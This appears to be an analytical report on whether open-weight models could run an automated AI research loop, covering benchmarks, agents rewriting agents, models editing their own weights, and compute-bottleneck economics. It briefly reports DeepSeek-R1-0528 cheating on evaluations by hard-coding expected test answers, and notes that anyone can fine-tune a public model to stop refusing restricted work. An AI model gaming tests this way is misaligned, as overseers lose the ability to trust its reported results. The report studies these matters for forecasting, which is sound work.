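The best public model of the six, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had about a third of o3's time horizon. METR compared the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 with the frontier of late 2024. OpenAI's o1, released just under six months before R1-0528, was the first proprietary model in METR's data with a longer horizon. But R1-0528's true horizon could be anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes, and METR spent only about one working day adapting its harness to each model. METR also counted 15 attempts by R1-0528 to cheat, usually by writing in the answers the automatic tests expected.

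PostTrainBench runs last ten hours, but that length isn't directly comparable to METR's time horizons, because METR times tasks by human effort and much of a PostTrainBench run is spent waiting for a training job. A model with a half-hour horizon might complete some of PostTrainBench's steps but be unable to recover when a training run fails, which would fit the very low scores of the older public models.

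Independent tests give mixed support to developers' claims about their own models. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gave a less favourable assessment of the model as a whole. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but put its overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

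PostTrainBench results support Zhipu's claim. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%, between Opus 4.7 (28.6%) and Opus 4.8 (32.9%) in the same harness. GPT-5.2 had scored 21.4% in March. If CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2's general capability is right, the model was considerably better at this kind of AI research than that assessment would suggest. This makes K3.1 Pro's general scores weaker evidence of its research ability, since it could also be better at research than those scores suggest.

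There are more mundane explanations. GPT-5.2 used a different harness. GLM-5.2 also came out three months after PostTrainBench, so Zhipu had time to train on similar tasks, though it may not have. AI4AI-Bench did not appear until August, so such training is less of a concern there. K3 did respectably on that benchmark, but GLM-5.2 was not included.

A developer's claims about its own use of AI are harder to check than claims about scores. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The smaller model's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's help. The work sounds similar to the tasks in PostTrainBench, where Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored only about four points below Sol, so public models could probably give some of the same help. But OpenAI didn't specify in its statement which parts of the work Sol did or how much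 people had to correct.

### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question agreed to grade the agent's work.

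One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen. Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper on each question that was good enough for a top conference. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. It could also send drafts for review to a second copy of the model and to three outside AI reviewing services.

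Kirgis and colleagues rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was nevertheless excellent: the agents ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The only technical obstacle the agents didn't overcome was a bug in the harness, which the organisers patched.

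The agents went wrong in deciding what to do. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it ended the exploration after five hours, when the first method had given some encouraging results. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Each left more than half of its budget for model use unspent, although its own reviewer had not accepted the paper.

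Over fifteen rounds, the reviewing copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the agents treated serious and minor flaws much the same. When a reviewer objected to the evidence, the agents usually narrowed the claim and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the harness alone is unlikely to explain them. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem, although the flaws they described did not depend on it.

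The study did not include a public model. Opus 4.8 and Sol both failed, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would probably have failed too, since they scored about a point below Opus on PostTrainBench and Sol did better than all three. K3.1 Pro is stronger and might have done better, but newer models did poorly on *TASTE*, so there is little reason to expect it.

### The same question with and without a score

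The question about tables of data shows why an agent can be good at benchmarks and bad at research. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, and then a new clinic starts sending much older patients. The model's predictions may become unreliable without anyone noticing. A detector should raise an alarm when the incoming data changes in a way that makes the predictions less reliable.

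Someone could turn this into a benchmark. They would collect, say, a hundred pairs of data sets, record which pairs differ in an important way, and score a detector by the share it classifies correctly. An agent could then try one signal from inside the model and get 55%, try another and get 61%, combine the two and get 64%, and continue until its time ran out. A bad idea would waste only an hour. The agent would never have to decide which data sets make a fair test, because the person who built the benchmark would have chosen them, or whether 64% is good enough to report, because the ranking would settle that.

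The agent in the study had to make those decisions itself. It tested a small set of hand-designed signals, and none of them worked. It then committed to a paper with a negative result, about 40 hours before its own schedule called for a decision. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to the conclusion that no internal signal could help "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had pointed out that six failed signals do not establish such a conclusion. The agent went through ten rounds of review and revision without looking for another signal.

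A researcher in that position would want to know why the signals had failed. Perhaps the data sets were too small to show an effect, the changes were ones no detector needs to catch, or the information was in a part of the model that nobody had looked at. Each possibility calls for a different experiment, and no running score shows which is worth a day's work. In the benchmark version, 55% followed by nothing would be a low score, and an agent trained to raise scores would keep trying. Without a score, the agent could write "no effect" and treat the task as done.

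People could help models by turning more research questions into benchmarks. This works when people know what would count as success, such as a faster training algorithm. Much of AI development may be like that, but Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at frontier laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it is the latter, the failures in their study matter less for an AI research loop than they seem to.

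### Skills public models have and lack

Public models can already do a complete cycle of small-scale post-training, from finding the data to testing the result. K3 could improve most of the training algorithms it worked on when given a repository and a metric, and its results were in the same range as those of proprietary models released around the same time. Neither AI4AI-Bench nor the PostTrainBench results in *TrainExplorer* include K3.1 Pro, which would probably do better on both.

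Public models' clearest measured weakness is persisting with a poor strategy. GLM-5.2 did this for hours on PostTrainBench until a harness gave it a list of alternatives. Nobody has directly measured whether public models can choose a worthwhile question or recognise when they have too little evidence, but the failures of Opus 4.8 and Sol make it unlikely that K3 or GLM-5.2 can do so reliably. It is also unknown whether public models can manage training runs on thousands of chips, because these tests used only one chip or, in Intology's variant, small models with a larger budget.

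On this evidence, a public model working alone would fall short of full automation, and more running time alone would not fix that if the model spent it refining the wrong idea. But a group of capable researchers could choose the questions, build the measures and tell the model when to give up on an approach. The gain from *TrainExplorer*'s reading list suggests that even modest guidance of this sort helps considerably.

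## How a public model can be improved after release

Most of those tests used public models as released. But anyone who has a model's weights can modify it, and the argument for restraint assumes that no modification will raise it above the automation threshold.

People who pay to use a model on its developer's servers have less freedom. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier models, including work on pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chips. Anthropic did not want to speed up developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, according to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. At first, Anthropic applied the limits by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings without telling users. Two days later,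 it switched to the method it already used for hacking and biology, in which a separate system detects restricted requests, a weaker model answers them, and the user is told. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reports that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic.

Moonshot cannot impose such a limit on copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that run on other people's hardware. Anyone running a copy can ask it for help with a pretraining pipeline and, if it refuses, train it to stop refusing. Anthropic's customers get a stronger model for most purposes, but Anthropic can stop that model from helping with the work a research loop needs.

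### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it try several times. If it solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1−p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, slightly better than one attempt by a model that succeeds half the time. Ten attempts raise the chance to 97%. On this arithmetic, a public model could make up for being months behind the frontier by running a few more times.

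In practice, the formula overestimates success because it uses an average success rate, and the model almost never solves some tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older public model from Meta that solves competition mathematics problems on 27% of attempts on average. The formula predicts that it would solve 96% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. Using the solve rate measured for each problem instead gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help much, since Google's Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems.

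Even when one attempt is right, someone has to pick it out. With enough attempts, Llama produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but choosing its most common answer gave the right one only about 43% of the time. A checker can do better, but only if it rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability τ (tau) and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has a probability a = τp of being correct and accepted, and a probability s = τp + f(1−p) of being accepted at all. If the user picks at random from the accepted answers, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct one is:

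(a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^n)

As n grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table shows the results when the model is right on 10% of attempts and the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | The user picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |
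| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Harder tasks need much better checkers. If the model is right only once in a hundred attempts, the same checker limits success to about 8%. Raising that limit to 90% would take a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in a thousand. Adding more AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges.

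Reliable checkers exist for proofs, for numerical problems with known answers and, less perfectly, for code with good tests. Few other fields have one, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) stresses. In AI research, a training run can show whether a finished idea worked, but someone first has to choose which ideas to test. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a checker of finished work does not necessarily help with choices made along the way. The best model in the original *TASTE* study agreed with experts about research proposals 60% of the time. As a rough illustration, a checker that accepted 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones would raise a 10% success rate to about 14% at most, however many ideas the model produced.

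### Agents that rewrite research agents

Repeated attempts at a task don't change the model, so the next task takes just as much work. A better harness, however, carries over from one task to the next. People designed the harness that raised GLM-5.2's score on PostTrainBench by seven points, but agents can now rewrite harnesses themselves. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, describes a system called ELITE that raised a coding agent's score on the software test SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model.

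The experiment closest to an AI research loop comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The system then runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks and grades its solutions on data the agent cannot see. It keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far.

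Over eight days, AIDE² graded the original agent, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one in weather forecasting. In two more runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

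Some of the changes addressed a weakness that GLM-5.2 had shown on PostTrainBench. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it could spend a whole run refining one approach. The final agent maintained several strategies, and every fifth step it tried a different one on the best solution so far. It also worked from short summaries instead of its full history. This made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.

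Weco's production agent did the rewriting throughout the eight-day run, although Huxiu describes each improved agent as taking charge of the next round. The run therefore showed that an agent can improve another agent many times, but not that the improved agent is better at making improvements. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test", in which they put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. They compared these with three runs under the production agent. The average final grade was 0.780 under the improved agent and 0.782 under the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but three runs each are too few to show that it was faster.

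AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose the rewrites and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to do the research tasks. Both models are proprietary, but the method doesn't require proprietary models. GLM-5.2, which is public, beat Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, so a public model could plausibly do the rewriting, though its results might be worse.

Such loops can also cost more than they are worth. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, compared several self-improvement methods with a very simple one, in which the agent keeps a short note and revises it after failures. They counted all the text the models read and wrote, measured in tokens (word fragments), both for doing the tasks and for improving the agent. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a public model, on 89 tasks in a computer terminal:

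| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 |
| Short note | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the harness) | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI (rewrites the harness, with safeguards against overfitting) | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 71.9% | 899 |

The short note beat Meta-Harness by only one task, but it used less than a third as many tokens. For the three expensive methods, checking whether proposed changes worked accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of improvement. The comparison favours the note because it spreads that cost over only 89 tasks. Over a million tasks, the cost of finding the same harness would be very small per task. In a research loop, however, each improvement may soon be replaced by another that also needs checking.

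### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Post-training changes the model itself. After reinforcement learning, a task that once took ten attempts may take one. Progress is slow on tasks the model almost never solves, because there are few successes to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of containing a success. A checker that accepts wrong answers does more harm during training than when choosing among attempts, because training teaches the model to repeat the mistakes.

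Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can add to a public model in about three months. On the new Artificial Analysis index, it scored at least 14 points above every earlier downloadable model, presumably including Kimi K3, and 12 points below the leader, the best released proprietary model. If K3 was included, post-training alone closed more than half of the gap between K3 and the leader.

The gains varied greatly by skill. On Moonshot AI's own test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, or about 12% fewer failures. On its test of exploiting software flaws, failures fell by 72%. Part of this contrast may come from differences in the tests' difficulty, but a short exploit is also much easier to practise and check than a long project.

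Moonshot also describes a project that looks more like research. K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human and improved its controller over 167 rounds of work. At first the figure collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model switched to running experiments on how the simulated body moved. GLM-5.2 had failed to make that kind of switch on PostTrainBench without help from a harness. But developers pick their best examples, and in this one the model could check its progress by seeing whether the figure fell over.

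Moonshot says that each addition of computing power to its reinforcement learning brought "stable, predictable returns". If that continues, more training would improve the same base model beyond K3.1 Pro. But one before-and-after comparison cannot show when the returns will shrink, and few people who download the model have Moonshot's resources.

### Help from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, if possible, its written reasoning, and fine-tunes the weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model can then learn to solve problems it would almost never have solved by itself, which is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning.

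Interconnects argues that a model's written reasoning is especially effective for distillation, and suspects that companies cannot stop their models from revealing it without making the models less capable. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, and Fable 5 has a system that detects suspected distillation attempts and passes them to Opus 4.8. Interconnects criticizes Anthropic for disclosing too little for outsiders to judge its claims. Developers who break a competitor's terms of service also have little reason to publish the results, so it is hard to know how much of any public model's ability comes from distillation.

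Imitation alone gives a model no obvious way to surpass its teacher. If a restraint stopped the frontier from advancing, distillation could help public models catch up, but to go further they would need a way to recognise answers better than the teacher's. Laboratories can also keep their strongest models private, so that outsiders cannot imitate them. Distilling a public model into a smaller one avoids this problem and lets the ability run on less compute, which matters to a loop that needs many copies.

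A stronger model can also alter a weaker one directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small public model from Alibaba, and asked Astra to improve the smaller model's mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python code and test the model on practice problems. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Franzen reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026) that this took 158 turns of conversation and 20.3 hours, including almost five hours waiting for a service to recover.

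Astra had fixed a fault that kept the model from using the ability it already had. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space to answer. Astra's edit weakened the internal signal behind the repetition, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the same approach barely helped a model that rarely repeats itself, whose score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Letting Astra run more tests did not always help. When it could run the Qwen model 25 times instead of 50, the mathematics score reached only 14.1%, and another score was lower than with 10 runs. Each figure comes from a single attempt by Astra, so some of this may be luck. An audit found that changing the model's settings recovers much of the lost performance, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining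 at MIT*.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) objects that a competent human researcher would have found the same fix by the same method. That is a fair reply to claims of superhuman skill, but an AI research loop needs only AI that matches competent researchers. Goedecke's more relevant objection is that training is normally a better way to change weights than editing them by hand, so AI will speed up research mainly by improving training.

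### A model that edits its own weights

Later in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the stronger model from the procedure in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, a public model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. In each session, the model could run up to 20 batches of tests on itself and execute code up to 200 times, but they blocked all training. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single chip. The best edit to the weights raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen.

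This gain of 6.6 points came from the best of eight separate sessions, each of which started from the original weights. The paper presents it as the result of eight sessions over which accuracy only rose, which makes it sound as if each session built on the last. The model withdrew or abandoned its edits in five sessions and submitted one in each of the other three, with gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so accuracy only rose because the edits came in order of increasing size. Since the sessions differed only in their random seeds, there was a one-in-six chance of that order. The experiment therefore does not show that improvements accumulated across sessions.

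The gain also comes from much the same source as the one at MIT. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers within the length limit and got 86% of those right. After the best edit, it finished 73.9% and still got 86% of those right. The edit apparently helped the model finish more often without improving its reasoning in the answers it finished.

In another test, Fan and colleagues overwrote a few rows of a copy's weights with noise, after which it solved no problems. The undamaged model found the faulty part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model on the same problems. This is impressive debugging, but the repair again restored an ability instead of adding one.

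Model size made a large difference. Given the same task, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed their weights more or less at random and broke themselves. K3.1 Pro is much larger than any of these and might find better edits, but it may also have fewer simple faults left to fix.

### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if an improved system can make the next improvement faster or larger than its predecessor could. Among these experiments, only Weco's ignition test measured this directly, and its results did not distinguish the two agents. Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session but have not tried it. A single successful round is weak evidence about r, the returns to research, because easy faults and missing features are fixed first.

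Combining these methods is the most likely way to get compounding gains. A public model could try checkable tasks many times, train on its successes, rewrite its harness to suit its new abilities, and move on to harder tasks. Each round would start from a better model, and some of what it learned, such as faster training code, would make the next round take less compute. Nothing in the evidence rules this out for coding and other work with reliable checks. Moonshot's large gains on exploits suggest that a few rounds could improve a model substantially.

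Research judgement is harder to train. Training a model to choose better research directions requires evidence of which choices were good, and getting that evidence may take weeks of experiments for each choice. Someone improving a public model could therefore make it much better at carrying out experiments but hardly better at choosing them. By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that had not sped up would then limit the overall speedup. People could choose the experiments instead, as they do at Anthropic, but the loop would then depend on good researchers as well as a good model.

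The weakest point in the argument for restraint is its assumption about post-training. No published experiment has raised a public model above the automation threshold, but Kimi K3 showed that a public model's ability at release is a poor guide to what it can do three months later.

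## How much computing power a research loop needs

A research loop needs chips for three jobs: running the AI researchers, testing their ideas, and training the model that will replace them. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of chips for any of these jobs as a possible bottleneck. The jobs need very different amounts of computing power. A thousand chips could run thousands of agents that use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but would take about four years to pretrain one new model of the same size.

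### Running the researchers

TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters are in alternative blocks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them. Writing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter:

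operations per token = 2 × 104 billion ≈ 2.08 × 10^11

Suppose a chip performs 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a tenth of the H200's rated peak for 8-bit arithmetic. Then:

tokens per second = (2 × 10^14) / (2.08 × 10^11) ≈ 960

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip supports about 19 agents. A thousand chips support about 19,000, working day and night.

This estimate leaves out the text that agents read. A new token of input takes about as much arithmetic as a token of output, so if agents read nine new tokens for each one they write, the thousand chips support only 1,900 agents. Storing text the model has already processed avoids much of this arithmetic, which is why Moonshot charged a tenth as much for stored input to Kimi K3 as for new input.

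The estimate also leaves out the time chips spend reading weights from memory. In each pass, the chips write one token for every agent. Together, 300 agents use almost every expert, so the chips must read nearly all 1.4 terabytes of weights. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77 terabytes a second, so each pass takes at least 18 milliseconds and no agent can write more than 55 tokens a second. Reading the agents' stored text and sending data between chips slow the agents further. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips.

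Moonshot's prices offer a rough check on the estimate of 19,000 agents. If a chip costs $3 an hour and generates 960 tokens a second, its output costs about $0.87 per million tokens. Willison gives Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro's output as $10 per million, more than eleven times as much. Some of the difference must be profit and idle capacity, but its size suggests that the estimate is optimistic. Even a tenth as many agents would be a large research staff by headcount, though they would all have the same weaknesses in judgement.

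A small group can run the model with much less hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses Kimi K3's experts to 2.5 bits per parameter so the model fits on a single server with eight H200s. K3.1 Pro is the same size, so the same method should work for it, though heavy compression can make a model less accurate. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so an eight-chip server costs at least a few hundred thousand dollars.

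### Training a successor

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. Pretraining a successor the same size as K3.1 Pro on 40 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. At the same speed per chip as before, that would take a thousand chips about four years, or 100,000 chips two weeks.

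A group with a thousand chips therefore could not pretrain a new model of this size for each cycle of the loop. It would have to improve the public model through post-training and better harnesses. But large-scale post-training also takes a lot of computing power. Moonshot AI used far more to post-train K3.1 Pro than to post-train Kimi K3, and reinforcement learning uses chips that could otherwise run research agents.

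### Why more researchers may not help

Agents can propose thousands of changes to a training method in a day, but finding out which ones help requires training models. Economists disagree about how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

They usually describe the problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour, from people and AI together, and K the computing power available for experiments. The research input R in the growth equation is then:

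R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) measures how much experiments matter. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the model Cotra used to estimate the boost to labour at Anthropic.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. R therefore cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many researchers there are. The table shows the factor by which R rises when compute stays fixed and γ is 0.5.

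| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The last three rows are almost the same at ten times the labour. A laboratory that had increased its research labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates Anthropic has, could not easily tell from its own progress whether it would later reach a limit.

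Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a loop on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r, the returns to research, exceed 1. If σ = 1, (1−γ) × r must exceed 1, because only the labour share of research input, 1−γ, grows. With γ = 0.5, r would have to be above 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts compute's share, γ, at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to about a third of r, below 1.

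If σ is below 1, R levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

The limit is proportional to experiment compute, K, so it is especially severe for a small group. At σ = 0.83, unlimited labour raises a laboratory's research input 32-fold. A group with a hundredth of that laboratory's experiment compute could never exceed 0.32 times the laboratory's original research input, even with unlimited agents.

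### Estimates from both sides

Epoch AI argued for a tight limit by comparing AI research with manufacturing, where economists have estimated σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. It argued that a loop with that elasticity would die out before software became ten times more efficient. It also said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would mean that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by only 2 to 100 times. He finds a limit below 10 implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. Manufacturing data also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of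 two, so they are weak evidence of what happens when labour grows a thousandfold. The data also reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would restrict a loop only in its later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

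Some of this reasoning applies poorly to today's public models, because it assumes that good judgement will reduce the number of experiments needed, and judgement seems to be these models' weak point.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If computing power and employees are good substitutes, a company should shift strongly toward whichever has become cheaper. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would put no limit on the benefit from more researchers.

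They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper over the decade, but models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

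The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. When the second version controls for training compute, only headcount varies, so the estimate near zero may be largely a result of the assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption could make this estimate "badly wrong". The estimate of 2.58 depends on the same assumption and does not account for growth in model size.

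More recent theory has not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but does not model the bottleneck this would create.

### Learning from small experiments

Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models. Suppose more efficient software reduces the computing power needed for experiments at the same rate as it reduces the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Then K and L both grow in proportion to A, so R does too, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. But if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest training run, and those runs grow with each advance, efficiency gains do not increase the number of useful experiments researchers can run.

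In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers this question a crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion. For a group with few chips, the size of the experiments limits how many it can run. An experiment a thousandth the size of the pretraining run described above takes 2.5 × 10^22 operations. A thousand chips can finish one in about 35 hours, or roughly 250 a year. If only full-sized experiments give reliable answers, the same chips can finish one about every four years.

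Some historical evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough for algorithmic progress. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run fell significantly over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. However, progress might have been faster with more of them, and the number of researchers also grew. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may work badly for the far larger GPT-4. They also show that extrapolating from experiments a thousandth the size gives researchers a thousand times as many experiments but does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

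The computing power needed also depends on the kind of improvement. Researchers can test faster low-level code by timing it, without training a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that reduced the training time of language models by 1%. Testing a harness change only requires running the model on a set of tasks. Computing power matters most for new pretraining methods and architectures, because testing them requires training a model from scratch.

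Public weights also help with post-training research. A group that downloads K3.1 Pro can test a fine-tuning method directly on a near-frontier model instead of extrapolating from results on a tiny one. The group still needs enough chips to fine-tune a very large model, but far fewer than it would need to train one from scratch, because Moonshot has already done the pretraining.

### Who has the chips

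Researchers usually measure large stocks of AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that just over 60 of the largest AI data centres amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026, though the list includes some sites still under construction. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

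The leading US laboratories control a large and growing share of AI computing power. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The same source finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At an assumed $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, $10 billion a quarter would pay for about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

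AI computing power may become more concentrated. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to account for half of new capacity by the end of 2027, when new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

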